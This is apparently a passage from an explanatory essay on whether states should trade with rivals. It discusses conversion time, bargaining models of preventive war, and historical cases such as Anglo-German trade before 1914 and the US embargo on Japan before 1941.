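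Officials could have predicted something like this from Wright's learning curve. Japan did not export weapons, so the F-2 could never sell in large numbers, while American and licensed factories have built more than 4,500 F-16s. That is more than five doublings beyond the F-2's 94, enough to cut the labour in each aircraft by about 70% if each doubling saves 20%. Critics of the deal had a better argument about design skills, which engineers can take from a fighter to an airliner, but those skills were not enough to make Mitsubishi a rival to Boeing.

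#### Satellites

Japan's government bought communications satellites from Japanese makers to help them catch up with American ones. In 1989 the United States named this an unfair practice under Super 301, a provision that directed trade officials to identify priority foreign barriers and threatened retaliation if they remained. In *U.S. Political Pressure and Economic Liberalization in East Asia*, Ito treats Super 301 as pressure that sought gains for the United States alone, unlike talks on opening Japan's markets that also benefited Japanese consumers.

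In 1990 Japan agreed to open the bidding for all government satellites except research satellites. The telephone company NTT then ordered its next pair from an American manufacturer. Here the American response probably did matter, because Japanese firms had few foreign customers and needed government orders to gain experience. Losing those orders early interrupted the cycle in which sales lower costs and lower costs bring more sales.

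#### High-definition television

The fear about television rested on a long chain of compounding gains. Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, had worked on high-definition television since the 1960s. The new sets would need many memory chips and advanced screens, so whoever sold them would make the most chips, learn fastest, and go on to lead in computers and eventually in military electronics. In 1989 an American industry association asked for $1.35 billion in federal support. The Bush administration, whose economic advisers opposed picking winners, refused.

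Japan lost its lead anyway. Its thirty years of experience with analogue high-definition television had given it little protection against an all-digital system, which the American company General Instrument proposed in 1990. American regulators adopted a digital standard in 1996, and NHK ended its analogue high-definition service in 2007.

However, the United States did not get the industry that supporters of the subsidy had wanted. Zenith, the last large American television maker, sold control to the South Korean firm LG in 1995, and Asian companies went on to make nearly all the screens. The supporters were right that American firms would not make the sets, but wrong that this would cost the United States its lead in computing.

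### Why Japan's lead did not keep growing

Japan's share of world chip sales peaked at about half in 1988 and had fallen to about a tenth by 2019. Japan's last large maker of standard memory chips, Elpida, went bankrupt in 2012, and the American company Micron bought it.

American pressure may explain part of this. In a 1986 agreement, Japan promised to stop selling chips below cost and to give foreign firms more access to its market. But the agreement also raised the price of memory chips, which increased Japanese firms' profits and made it easier for South Korean firms to enter the market. Imitation and spillovers helped Samsung become the largest memory producer by the early 1990s. It had licensed early designs from Micron and hired engineers with experience in the United States and Japan.

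The other main response was Sematech, a research consortium that 14 American chip companies formed in 1987 with $100 million a year of federal money. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, estimated that it led members to cut their own research spending by a total of about $300 million a year. They concluded that members were sharing research instead of duplicating it. Sharing may have made them more efficient, but the estimate is weak evidence that public money bought a large increase in research.

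Japan also had its own troubles. The yen roughly doubled against the dollar between 1985 and 1988, and a financial crash followed in the early 1990s. Japanese firms were strongest in memory chips, while the fastest growth moved to microprocessors and software. No one can say exactly how much each cause contributed. The television dispute is the most informative of the three on this point, because Japan's lead vanished even though the U.S. government refused the subsidy. The government's choice of a broadcasting standard did help American firms, however.

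The forecasters also projected Japan's catch-up growth into the future. Japan's economy grew by about 10% a year in the 1960s, when it could copy much of what richer countries already did. It grew by about 4% a year in the 1980s and little more than 1% in the 1990s. Mastanduno notes that the American share of world output fell from 45% in the late 1940s to 25% by the late 1960s, then stayed about the same until the late 1980s. Americans felt the decline most keenly in the 1970s and 1980s, after most of it had happened.

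Peaceful gains can compound, even though Japan did not pull away. In 1987, while Washington was arguing about Japan, Taiwan's government helped found TSMC, which makes chips designed by other companies. TSMC started well behind the leading chipmakers and now makes most of the world's most advanced processors.

### Signs of a compounding gain

Evidence on whether a deal raises the rival's growth rate has to come from the industry concerned, not from the rival's national growth figures. A deal that raised the growth of a $20 trillion economy by only 0.01 percentage points a year would make it about $20 billion larger after ten years, but no statistical office measures growth that precisely.

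The easiest thing to check is what the rival receives. A shipment of chips helps the rival until the chips wear out, while a method for designing chips, or two years working beside the seller's engineers, may improve every chip it makes afterwards. A shipment can still raise the rival's rate of growth if the chips are used for research it could not otherwise do, so the official should also find out who will use them.

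The official should then look at what happened the last time the technology changed. If the leaders in one generation usually lead in the next, experience is carrying over. TSMC's customers, for example, bring it their new designs years in advance, and the revenue from each generation pays for the next. In memory chips, by contrast, the lead passed from American firms to Japanese ones and then to a Korean one within about 15 years. When newcomers catch up that quickly, it is good evidence that what the leaders learn spreads to other firms.

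It also matters whether the rival can sell enough to keep learning. The F-2 had one customer, while TSMC sells to competing chip designers worldwide. If the rival's only large market is the home state, the home state can stop the learning later by closing that market, so it has less reason to refuse the first deal.

Finally, the official should ask how far the rival is from the best existing technology. A country that is far behind may grow very quickly after a deal, then slow down as it runs out of things to copy. Fast growth in a country already at the frontier is more worrying, because it must come from the country's own abilities. All of these signs take time to appear. A generation of memory chips lasted about three years, so it takes at least six years to see whether a lead survives two changes of generation. The rival may have used the lead militarily before then.

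## Compare the speed of the power shift with the time to respond

A rival's gain does military harm only once the rival can use it to fight. This delay, the conversion time, determines how long the home state has to respond. Many governments have kept trading with the enemy during war, so they have had to estimate the delay for each product.

### What governments sell to an enemy

In *Trade in War* (2025), the political scientist Mariya Grinberg asks why governments allow trade that can strengthen the army they are fighting. India exported steel, iron and coal to Pakistan during their 1965 war, and Britain allowed some trade with Germany until October 1, 1918, about six weeks before the First World War ended. Grinberg argues that governments judge each product separately, by how quickly the enemy could put it to military use and how much revenue a ban would cost.

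Conversion time has up to four parts. The enemy has to arrange the purchase, move the goods, manufacture what its army needs and, where private firms do the trading, collect taxes from them. A crate of rifles needs little more than transport. Grinberg notes that it takes less than a day to get from wheat to bread, but about 22 months to get from a metal bolt to a finished F-35 fighter. Stockpiles lengthen the delay. If an army already has a month's supply of gunpowder, more gunpowder won't help it fight until that supply runs out, although its government could resell the extra and buy food for the troops.

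The cost of a ban depends mainly on whether the home state can find another buyer or supplier. Oil exporters can usually find another buyer, but a country whose factories rely on something only the enemy makes will also lose the factories' output and the taxes on it. The table shows the policy Grinberg expects in each case.

| | Enemy can convert the gain quickly | Enemy needs a long time to convert it |
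|---|---|---|
| A ban would cost a lot of revenue | Trade, to protect the state's long-term security | Trade, for both reasons |
| A ban would cost little revenue | Ban | Trade, because the enemy cannot use the gain in this war |

A "long time" means longer than the government expects the war to last. A product that takes eight months to convert is safe to sell in a six-month war but not in a two-year one. How much revenue a government will give up depends on what it could lose in the war. A government fighting for survival will ban goods that it would keep trading in a border dispute.

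This reasoning largely ignores what the enemy gains after the war. Grinberg argues that the winner can impose terms on the loser, that the enemy's next war may be against another country, and that a neutral country would often have taken over the trade anyway. The argument is weakest for rivals who fight repeatedly. India and Pakistan went to war again in 1971, and by then Pakistan could have put almost anything it bought in 1965 to military use.

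#### Dyes in the First World War

Britain's textile industry depended on German coal-tar dyes. Before the First World War, the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for commerce, concluded that British producers could not meet the country's demand for them. In 1912 the army's General Staff advised the committee planning wartime trade not to count on a war lasting less than six months. *Trade in War* recounts that the committee took this to mean the war would not be especially long.

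Britain therefore began the war by banning exports of products such as ammunition, aeroplanes and surgical bandages, while protecting trade in dyes and sugar. For the first six months, merchants could send hemp, flax and tallow to Germany, and the government licensed imports of German dyes in return. These goods had to pass through neutral countries because Britain had banned direct trade for nationalistic reasons. In early 1915, when British leaders realized that the western front would not move soon, they banned many more products. By the end of 1916 they had given up most of the trade they had considered too important to lose. Grinberg calculates that Britain's first export bans covered only 20% of the goods it eventually kept from the enemy, and that about half of those goods were still legal to export in August 1915.

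Germany loosened its policy in 1917. It was short of food and foreign currency, but its leaders expected unrestricted submarine warfare to win the war within six months. They allowed dye makers to sell directly to enemy countries at very high prices, even when the dyes had military uses. *Trade in War* explains that the leaders thought the buyers would have no time to benefit, while Germany could use the money immediately. They had applied the test of conversion time, but they badly misjudged how long the war would last. It continued for another 21 months, and the submarine campaign helped bring the United States into it.

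Governments often underestimate how long wars will last, which tends to lead them to sell too much. They can also misjudge which products will matter. Britain's first list left out machine guns and tools for digging trenches. The machine guns were missing because British planners had prepared for a different kind of war. Conversion time cannot explain that omission, since a soldier can use a machine gun almost immediately.

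#### How much trade survives a war

Grinberg studied what governments permitted, which can differ greatly from how much trade takes place. *Sleeping with the Enemy* (Barbieri and Levy, 1999) measured trade before and after wars between several pairs of states. In most cases, war did not significantly change the trading relationship, and where trade fell, it usually recovered. *The Impact of War on Trade* (Anderton and Carter, 2001) examined more pairs and found clearer disruption, especially in wars between major powers.

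Poor records make it hard to settle the disagreement. Official statistics often have no figures for trade between countries at war, and some researchers have filled the gaps with zeros. Goods that travel through a neutral port appear as trade with the neutral country. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that war always ends trade, but Barbieri and Levy's result is a poor guide to a long war between great powers.

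In a six-month war, a government can ignore a gain that its enemy would need ten years to convert into military power. A long-term rival in peacetime will still be there in ten years, so officials can't ignore the gain. Grinberg therefore warns against simply applying the wartime rule to peace. Officials have to decide how far ahead to look, and models of bargaining between states help with that.

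### How small concessions add up

Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* models two states, a challenger and a defender, that repeatedly divide a territory. In each period, the challenger proposes a division, and the defender must accept it or fight. A war harms both sides and eliminates the loser.

In the model, new territory changes the odds of winning a war only from the next period on, so the conversion time is one period. A defender that fights immediately still faces the army the challenger had before it gained the territory.

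Fearon proved that the defender will not fight over the first small demand if neither state likes to gamble with its territory, they can divide the territory as finely as they want, and a small change in territory causes only a small change in the odds of winning. In each period, the challenger asks for just enough to leave the defender no better off fighting, and the defender gives way. Thomas Schelling called this "salami tactics", because the challenger takes one thin slice at a time.

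In the simplest case, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and the challenger takes a slice of

*c*(1 − *δ*)²

in each period. Here *c* is what a war would cost the defender, measured against the benefit of holding the whole territory for one period, and *δ* is the weight states give to the next period relative to this one. If *c* is 1 and *δ* is 0.9, each slice is 1% of the territory. If territory did not affect military strength, the defender would give up 10% at once and nothing after that. Because territory does affect strength, the defender resists harder and takes ten periods to lose the same 10%. But the demands do not stop there, and if the two states start with half each, the defender has nothing left after 50 periods.

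The outcome depends on how strongly territory affects the odds. The table uses the same values of *c* and *δ* and starts from an equal division.

| Effect of 1% more territory on the challenger's chance of winning | What happens to the defender |
|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | It keeps conceding until its share approaches 30%, then holds |
| 1 percentage point | It loses everything after 50 periods |
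| 2 percentage points | It loses everything after 26 periods |

In the first case, a defender with 30% of the territory still has a 40% chance of winning a war, so it would rather fight than concede more. Fearon associates this case with conditions that favour defence. In the last case, which favours attack, the starting position matters a great deal. If the challenger had begun with less than 40% of the territory, it would have had to make the concessions itself, even though it makes the proposals.

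An official who approves a series of exchanges could be in the defender's position, since no single exchange may be worth a confrontation. But the model is too pessimistic for most trade, because the home state profits from each exchange, while the defender gets nothing in return for a slice of territory. The model also leaves out a defender's ability to find allies or shift more of its income into arms. If each period lasts a year, a real state would have 50 years to do either.

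#### When a small concession leads to war

Fighting can follow when a small concession causes a sudden jump in military strength. Suppose each state holds one bank of a river. The challenger has a 70% chance of winning a war now. If it gets even a narrow strip on the far bank, its chance rises to 90%, because the river no longer protects the defender.

With *c* still at 1 for both states and *δ* at 0.9, a war now is worth 60% of the territory to the challenger and 20% to the defender in the long run, with the other 20% lost to fighting. Both would do better with a 70:30 division, but to reach it the defender must let the challenger cross the river, and the challenger could then demand everything. The defender would keep its half for one more period, and if it then got nothing, its long-run share would be worth only 5% of the territory. So the defender fights, and both states end up worse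 off than if the challenger could have promised to stop at 70%.

This is the commitment problem, because both sides prefer a settlement but one will later have the power and a reason to break it. Fearon's example of territory that could create such a jump in power is the Golan Heights, high ground between Israel and Syria. War can also follow when the states cannot divide what they are arguing about. A state that cares enough about the future may then fight over the smallest possible concession, because even that would permanently weaken it.

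In both situations, war breaks out only when one state is moderately stronger than the other. When the two are about equally strong, neither has enough to gain from attacking. When one is far weaker, war would be so bad for it that it concedes or accepts what it has.

The size of a sale may therefore matter less than whether it takes the rival past a threshold. Another thousand trucks make an army somewhat more mobile, but the last component a state needs for its first nuclear weapon could cost much less and change the military balance far more.

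### When a slow shift is enough for war

A rival can also become stronger through its own growth, without anyone conceding anything. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found a condition under which a change in relative strength leads to war even if both states know each other's strength and intentions. Set the value of everything the two states can divide, now and in the future, at 1. Let *D*₀ be what the declining state can expect from fighting now, and *R*₁ what the rising state can expect from fighting next period. War follows if

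*D*₀ + *δR*₁ > 1

The rising state will not accept less than *R*₁ once it can get that much by fighting. Valued today, that leaves the declining state at most 1 − *δR*₁ if peace lasts. If the declining state can get more than that by fighting now, no peaceful offer will satisfy it. The rising state can give up everything it would receive this period, but this may not be enough, and the declining state cannot trust it to keep making concessions once it is stronger.

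Because this condition looks only one period ahead, it seems to imply that a shift must be fast to be dangerous. Krainin (2015) showed that a slow but persistent shift can also cause a preventive war, which is a war that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. The same reasoning applies to any later period *k*. If the rising state can expect *R*ₖ from fighting then, peace cannot last that long when

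*D*₀ + *δ*ᵏ*R*ₖ > 1

Suppose the declining state can expect 0.55 from fighting now. The rising state's prospects improve steadily for ten periods, and *δ* is 0.97.

| Periods ahead | What the rising state could get by fighting then | Its value today | Sum with the declining state's 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 1.03 |

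The declining state can get 0.55 by fighting now, but at most 0.52 from a peace that lasts until the rising state reaches its peak. Peace still seems possible if we look only one period ahead, because 0.93 is less than 1. The rising state's prospects improve by only about 0.03 each period.

The war may come only after some delay, as Krainin also found, so a few quiet years do not show that a shift is harmless. In this example, everything the states can divide in one period is worth 0.03. If the declining state expects fighting to be worth 0.545 next period, it does better to take the whole 0.03 now and attack later, for a total of about 0.56. If it expects fighting to be worth only 0.52 next period, waiting would bring a total of about 0.53, so it attacks now.

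These results matter even to an official who would never consider starting a war, because an exchange can create the problem. Suppose a technology sale raises the value today of the rising state's peak from 0.43 to 0.48. The sum then rises from 0.98, where the two states could stay at peace, to 1.03. Unless the sale also adds at least 0.03 to what the states have to divide, it makes lasting peace impossible, and both buyer and seller might have been better off without it.

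Between states with large nuclear arsenals, the condition is very hard to meet. If a war would leave the declining state with 0.1, the rising state would have to expect more than 0.9 from a later war, even though that war would destroy it too. In that case, the official has more reason to worry that the rival will use its new strength to make demands.

### How often decline has led to war

A declining state has other ways to respond. Schweller, in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, notes that shifts in power have only sometimes led to war. He finds that declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war, while declining democracies have accommodated the challenger, formed defensive alliances or built up their own forces. Britain, for example, gave way in several disputes around 1900 with the United States, which was overtaking it.

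Schweller's claim that no democracy has started a preventive war applies only to leading powers facing a challenger. Posen, in *Putin's Preventive War*, counts Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt as a preventive war, and Israel was a democracy.

That case also shows why conversion time matters. In September 1955 Egypt announced a large purchase of Soviet-designed weapons from Czechoslovakia, but its army needed time to learn to use the new tanks and jets. Israel used that time to buy weapons from France, and chose to attack 13 months after the announcement, before Egypt's army was fully trained.

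Posen argues that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine also fits the logic of preventive war. That does not show that fear of Ukraine's future strength caused the invasion. President Putin had also denied that Ukraine was a separate nation, and a leader who wants territory for other reasons may likewise attack before the target grows stronger.

In *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, Lee (2006) compares twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945 and argues that war is likely if the declining state plans to win by rapid manoeuvre, and unlikely if it expects to wear the enemy down. In Powell's terms, a state that expects a quick victory puts a higher value on fighting now. Twelve cases are too few to settle this, and leaders who already want a war may choose a plan that promises a quick one. Still, an official should find out how the rival's generals expect to win, as well as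 how fast its economy is growing.

### How to compare the three times

The official needs to estimate the conversion time, the response time and the planning horizon. The response time runs from the exchange until the home state has a response ready. The planning horizon is how far ahead the official counts gains and losses.

Suppose the rival needs five years to turn a purchase of machine tools into a stronger navy. The home state needs two years to notice, one to agree on a response and four to build it. That is seven years in all, which leaves it exposed for two. Regular inspections that cut the time to notice to six months would reduce that gap to half a year. If the home state ordered its own ships on the day it approved the sale, they would be ready a year before the rival's.

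Either measure may cost less than refusing the sale, though the home state has to pay for it out of its gain of 10. The official also has to ask whether the rival could take anything important, such as a weakly defended island, during the two exposed years. One round of shipbuilding will not be enough if the gain compounds.

Both estimates should be ranges. If the home state needs seven years to respond and the rival could convert the gain in three to seven, the home state could be exposed for anywhere from zero to four years. Overestimating the rival's delay is the more dangerous error, and it is more likely when the rival already has factories, trained crews and unfinished ships that lack only one part. Software can shorten the delay much further, so gains in AI may leave less time to respond than gains in shipbuilding.

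A home state may also have less time than it thinks. Before the First World War, most German industries told their government that their raw materials would last about three weeks if a blockade cut off imports, according to *Trade in War*. Factories that can build a response in four years are of little use if they run out of copper in the first month. Building its own stockpiles can therefore be a cheap way for the home state to gain time.

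The planning horizon should reach at least as far as the rival's peak. In the table of sums, an official who looked four periods ahead would see nothing wrong, because the total doesn't pass 1 until the seventh. Governments that face an election every few years may find it especially hard to plan that far ahead, because they will see the profit from an exchange in their own term and leave the harm to their successors.

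Looking further ahead also means relying on less certain forecasts. Suppose both states will learn next period whether the rival's growth will continue. The rival's later strength is worth 0.48 today if growth continues and 0.38 if it stops. The sum then exceeds 1 only if the chance of continued growth is above 70%. The warnings about Japan in the 1970s and 1980s would have looked different if the forecasters had attached a probability to each further year of growth.

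### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

If the rival promises, while it is still weak, never to use its new strength against the home state, the home state may no longer be able to punish a breach once the rival is strong. Keeping the promise would then depend on the rival's goodwill. Even if the rival's present leaders are sincere, they cannot bind the people who will govern in 15 years.

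In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Ukraine did not have full control of those weapons, and keeping them would have been expensive and risky. But giving them up left it less able to deter Russia from breaking the promise. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched its full-scale invasion in 2022.

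A promise is easier to believe when the rival would still lose something by breaking it. The home state could deliver machine tools in stages, for example, or keep control of the spare parts and software updates. Each stage gives it a chance to stop. But small concessions can also accumulate, each too minor to justify ending the cooperation. The arrangement protects the home state only while the rival needs the next delivery. If the rival will be able to make its own parts in three years but needs five to build the navy, the home state will lose its leverage two years before the ships are ready.

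## Work out what refusing to cooperate would change

If the rival can buy its machine tools elsewhere, control over spare parts gives the home state no leverage, and refusing the whole sale may achieve little. In the official's example, suppose other suppliers would replace 80% of what the rival loses. Refusal then removes only 4 of the rival's 20, while the home state gives up its own gain of 10. Each of those 4 units would have to cause the home state more than 2.5 units of harm for refusal to be worthwhile. Even if the rival spent all 4 on arms and the home state matched them one for one, each unit would cause only 1 unit of harm.

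The official has to estimate how much of the benefit the rival can replace. A rival that replaces every machine still loses something if the new ones cost more or work less well. Replacement also takes time. If the rival's factory stands idle for a year while it waits for new tools, the rival loses the full 20 that year and 4 in each later year, so a refusal just before a war may do far more damage than one during a long peace.

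The home state may also be able to replace some of its own loss. If it recovers 8 of its 10 units by selling the tools to someone else, it loses only 2 by refusing, and refusal breaks even if each of the rival's 4 units would have done half a unit of harm.

### Why refusal may achieve little among several great powers

Liberman doubts the value of refusing to cooperate partly because alliances shift. When there are several great powers, a state cannot be sure who its future enemies will be. In 1898 Britain and France nearly went to war over Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan, while some British ministers hoped for an alliance with Germany. In 1914 Britain fought beside France and Russia against Germany. If Britain had cut trade in 1898 to weaken the states it then feared most, it would have weakened its future allies.

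In the tariff game, a unit of income does 0.5 of harm if an adversary has it and 0.2 of good if an ally does. With these values, even a 30% chance that the rival will become an ally cuts the expected harm from 0.5 to 0.29.

Liberman expects relative gains to be small between the most threatening rivals. This is plausible because a country usually needs a large economy to threaten a great power, and two large economies tend to gain about equally from trading with each other. The assumption is less safe when a large, poor country is catching up with a rich one, since the poorer country may learn more from the exchange.

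Refusal can also make the rival more hostile. If a refusal prevents 20 units of harm and the home state loses 10 by refusing, it comes out 10 ahead. But if it would lose 1,000 in a war, a rise of one percentage point in the chance of war cancels that gain.

Earlier studies seemed to show that governments often pursue relative gains. Liberman objected that these studies did not separate policies meant to protect security from policies meant to increase prosperity. A government may try to limit a rival's gain because it fears the rival's army, or because it wants the profits and jobs for its own people. When the United States pressed Japan to open its satellite purchases in 1989, it could have wanted contracts for American firms whether or not it feared Japan. A researcher who counts such disputes as evidence of security fears will overestimate how often those fears prevent cooperation.

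One way to tell the motives apart is to ask whether the government expected to lose money. A government hopes to gain from a tariff that it uses to win business for domestic firms, but it knows that banning a profitable export for security reasons will lose money.

### Who would lose more

Liberman found support for his view in Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second. In *Compound Containment*, Kim (2022) explained both cases differently.

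Kim asks whether a leading power that is already arming against a challenger will also restrict trade. The answer depends on whether the restrictions would make the challenger lose more than the leading power, which in turn depends on which of them can find other trading partners. Other partners count as alternatives if, alone or together, they can replace most of what the old partner supplied or bought.

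The table uses the official's figures to illustrate the four possible cases. In it, a side with alternatives recovers 80% of its gain and a side without them recovers nothing. The fourth column shows how much harm each unit of gain denied to the rival would otherwise have to cause for refusal to be worthwhile.

| Who has alternative partners | Home state loses | Rival loses | Harm needed per unit | What Kim expects |
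|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the home state | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | It restricts trade |
| Neither side | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | It restricts trade |
| Both sides | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | It is indifferent |
| Only the rival | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | It keeps trading |

Kim thinks the second case is unrealistic in a modern world with many economic centres.

Making the rival lose more is not enough to justify refusal. In the top row the rival loses ten times as much as the home state, but refusal is still worthwhile only if each unit of income the rival loses would have done the home state at least a tenth of a unit of harm. If the rival would spend only 5% of its income on arms, and the home state can match that spending one for one, the harm is half that threshold. Kim's rule may describe how leading powers behave, but an official who followed it without asking how the rival would use its income would sometimes refuse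 deals worth having.

Kim also assumes that the challenger gains more from trade because its economy is smaller and less developed. That is doubtful for Britain and Germany, whose economies were of similar size by 1913.

### Britain's trade with Germany before 1914

Britain's trade deficit with Germany grew from about £6 million in 1895 to £39 million in 1913, when Britain bought about £80 million of goods from Germany and sold it about half as much. Germany was building a battle fleet during these years, and Britain responded by building more warships and making agreements with France and Russia. In 1903 Joseph Chamberlain, then colonial secretary, began campaigning for tariffs on foreign goods, with lower rates for the empire. He argued that a nation should measure its greatness against other nations rather than against its own past.

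The deficit was a poor measure of Germany's relative gain, because British industry made money from what it imported. The Duke of Devonshire, a leading opponent of tariffs and former chairman of an iron and steel company, remarked that nobody bought German steel "to look at or to put in his pocket". Kim reports that about 43% of the steel castings and 10% of the steel plates used in Britain in 1912–13 came from Germany, and that shipbuilders were among the best customers for German steel. British yards built about 60% of the world's new ships between 1909 and 1913, and British shipping earned about £100 million a year.

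Germany could have replaced much of what it bought from Britain. Two thirds of these imports by value were staples such as coal, fish and textiles, along with some machinery and finished metal goods. The Board of Trade judged that losing them would only inconvenience Germany temporarily. Germany could also have sold more elsewhere. It already exported almost four times as much to Russia as Britain did, and trade treaties had opened several other European markets to its goods. Even within Britain's own empire, only Canada was willing to discriminate against German products.

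Before 1914, Britain therefore did not impose retaliatory tariffs on Germany or adopt a system of imperial preference. It took only minor steps, such as the Merchandise Marks Act of 1887, which led to the label "Made in Germany", and a 1907 patent law that pressured foreign patent holders to manufacture in Britain.

Liberman and Kim can both explain this restraint. The speeches and cabinet papers support Kim in one respect, because they show that ministers worried about Britain's relative position and that free traders answered Chamberlain on the same grounds. Herbert Asquith, a future prime minister, called retaliation a boomerang that would wound Britain more severely than its industrial rivals.

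But few of these statements show that ministers feared German income because it would pay for warships. Much of the debate concerned jobs, costs and the price of food. Free trade was also popular. In 1906, 98% of Liberal candidates defended it in their election addresses, and their party won by a landslide. Kim replies that politicians led public opinion on trade instead of following it. That fairly describes Chamberlain, but it does not show what Asquith would have done if free trade had lost votes. Liberman's distinction between security and prosperity therefore weakens Kim's evidence as well as that of the earlier studies.

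#### Would less trade have weakened the German army?

Cutting trade might have made it easier for Germany to recruit soldiers. Rowe, in *World Economic Expansion and National Security in Pre–World War I Europe*, starts from the Stolper–Samuelson theorem, under which more trade benefits the owners of whatever a country has in abundance compared with the rest of the world. Britain, France and Germany were rich in labour and capital, the two things armies and navies needed most. As trade expanded, their governments had to compete for both with other employers and investors.

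Britain, which relied on volunteers, needed 34,000 army recruits a year between 1910 and 1913 but attracted an average of 28,577. It lowered the minimum height for recruits from 5 feet 8 inches in 1861 to 5 feet 3 inches by 1914. By Rowe's reasoning, a fall in trade would have made workers cheaper to recruit and less inclined to resist conscription.

This is compatible with Gowa's argument that trade frees resources for the army, since both effects can operate at once. Trade makes a country rich enough to pay for more soldiers, and it also raises what each soldier could earn elsewhere. Rowe describes the evidence as preliminary. Britain alone probably could not have reduced Germany's total trade enough to change German wages much. The shortage of recruits also did not make Europe safer. Rowe argues that it made each power fear it was falling behind, which gave governments a reason to fight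 sooner.

### Trade through neutrals and allies after 1914

The war tested how much of its trade Germany could replace. Before the war, Francis Oppenheimer, the British consul in Frankfurt, warned that Germany would be able to evade a blockade through Dutch and Belgian ports. Kim reports that once direct trade stopped, food and raw materials reached Germany through the Netherlands, Italy and Scandinavia. American exports to Europe almost quadrupled, and contemporaries presumed that most of the increase was going to Germany.

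They were probably wrong about "most", because Britain and France were also buying far more from the United States. American exports to Germany fell from about $345 million in the year to June 1914 to about $29 million the next year. Exports to the Netherlands and Scandinavia rose by roughly half that loss, and some of those goods stayed there because the neutrals had lost other suppliers. By this rough measure, the northern neutrals replaced less than half of what Germany had bought directly.

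Germany could also trade overland with its ally Austria-Hungary, which had bought £59 million of German goods in 1912. The Allies found it easier to replace lost trade because they controlled the sea. American exports to Britain rose from about $594 million in the year to June 1914 to about $1.5 billion two years later. Britain had imported 90% of its synthetic dyes from Germany in 1913, but it built up its own dye industry during the war, so its dependence was less permanent than the free traders' arguments suggested.

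Germany's trade through neutral countries shrank when more suppliers joined the refusal to trade with it. Britain pressed neutral countries to import no more than they had needed before the war, and the United States restricted its own exports to them after it entered the war in 1917. An estimate of Germany's replacement rate made in 1903 would have been much higher than one made in 1918.

### American trade with Japan before 1941

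The United States kept supplying Japan for years after it invaded China in 1937. In 1938 the State Department asked American firms to stop selling Japan aircraft and aircraft parts. In July 1939 the government gave notice that it would end its 1911 commercial treaty with Japan, removing a legal obstacle to wider restrictions. A year later Congress allowed the president to license exports. Roosevelt restricted aviation fuel and the best scrap iron in July 1940, all iron and steel scrap in October, and iron and steel products in December. On July 26, 1941, he froze Japanese assets in the United States, which soon stopped almost all trade.

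The table gives the value of the main American exports to Japan in millions of dollars, from the official figures that Kim reproduces.

| | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exports | 232.2 | 227.2 | 59.9 |
| Iron and steel scrap | 32.5 | 17.0 | 0 |
| Crude oil | 20.9 | 15.9 | 6.9 |
| Gasoline and lubricating oil | 12.5 | 27.2 | 16.1 |
| Raw cotton | 42.5 | 29.6 | 6.6 |
| Machinery and vehicles | 35.5 | 30.3 | 2.6 |
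| Copper | 27.6 | 24.6 | 5.1 |

Total exports hardly changed in 1940. Japan bought less crude oil but more than doubled its spending on gasoline and lubricating oil, and its oil stockpile shrank by only 5% between April 1939 and April 1941. Trade then fell sharply even before the freeze. Between January and late July 1941, exports ran at an annual rate of at most about $106 million, less than half the 1940 level.

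The case fits the top row of the table of alternatives. The United States could sell its oil, metals and machinery to countries at war with Germany, or use them for its own rearmament. It depended on Japan for nearly all its raw silk, but nylon and rayon were already replacing silk.

Estimates of the share of Japan's fuel that came from the United States range from 60% to 80%, and few other countries would or could sell it more. In October 1940 Japan asked for 3.15 million tons of oil and oil products from the Dutch East Indies. The companies there offered 1.1 million tons, or about 35%, but only 8% of the high-grade aviation gasoline it wanted, so Japan could replace little of a fuel its aircraft needed. Britain coordinated its export controls with Washington and suggested denying oil tankers to Japan.

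Kim treats access to alternative partners as mostly outside the leading power's control. But American policy helped limit Japan's access. The government bought up raw materials so that Japan could not, and State Department officials discussed making loans to Latin American countries conditional on their refusing to sell to Japan. Officials can therefore partly change the replacement rate.

#### What the Americans were trying to deny

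American officials openly told one another that they wanted to weaken Japan. In January 1939 one of them wrote that economic measures could not force Japan out of China, but were meant to prevent it from drawing enough strength from China to threaten American interests elsewhere. But the government told Japan that the United States needed the goods for its own defence. That was partly true. The United States was rearming, and might have restricted scrap and machine tools even without a quarrel with Japan.

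This was a clearer case of refusing to cooperate for security reasons than anything Britain did before 1914. But the order of the American restrictions supports Liberman's view that relative economic gains were not the main worry. Before the freeze, the major restrictions limited what Japan could buy but not what it could sell. Silk made up 62% of Japan's exports to the United States by value between 1937 and 1941, and it earned the dollars that paid for American oil. If the United States had worried mainly about Japan's income, it could have stopped buying silk first. Instead it restricted aircraft, then aviation fuel and scrap, which suggests that it was more worried about direct military use.

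#### Denial without peace

By mid-September 1941 the embargo was almost complete. Japanese planners expected their oil to last about two years, and they knew that the American navy would soon be much larger. Japan was in the position of a declining state, which may do better by fighting now than later. It attacked Pearl Harbor in December and captured the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies early in 1942.

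Japan might have moved south even without the embargo, and fuel shortages did eventually cripple its forces. Still, Liberman's warning that economic conflict can worsen a threat matters most when the rival has few other suppliers, as Japan did, because a refusal that denies the rival more also gives it more reason to take by force what it can no longer buy.

### When refusal pays

Refusal is most likely to work when the home state is the only supplier. The United States was close to that position with machinery after the Second World War. Kim found that other industrial countries needed everything they could make to rebuild their own factories and cities. The Soviet Union imported about $150 million of American goods in 1947, over two thirds of which was machinery and vehicles.

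The United States had to do without Soviet manganese, which is essential for making steel. But in 1949 it could get 1.4 million of the about 1.6 million tons it needed from elsewhere. Its main potential competitors were also becoming its allies, and in a bipolar world they had few other powers to turn to, as Gowa's argument suggests. Liberman's scepticism was about a world of several great powers, so this case does not contradict it.

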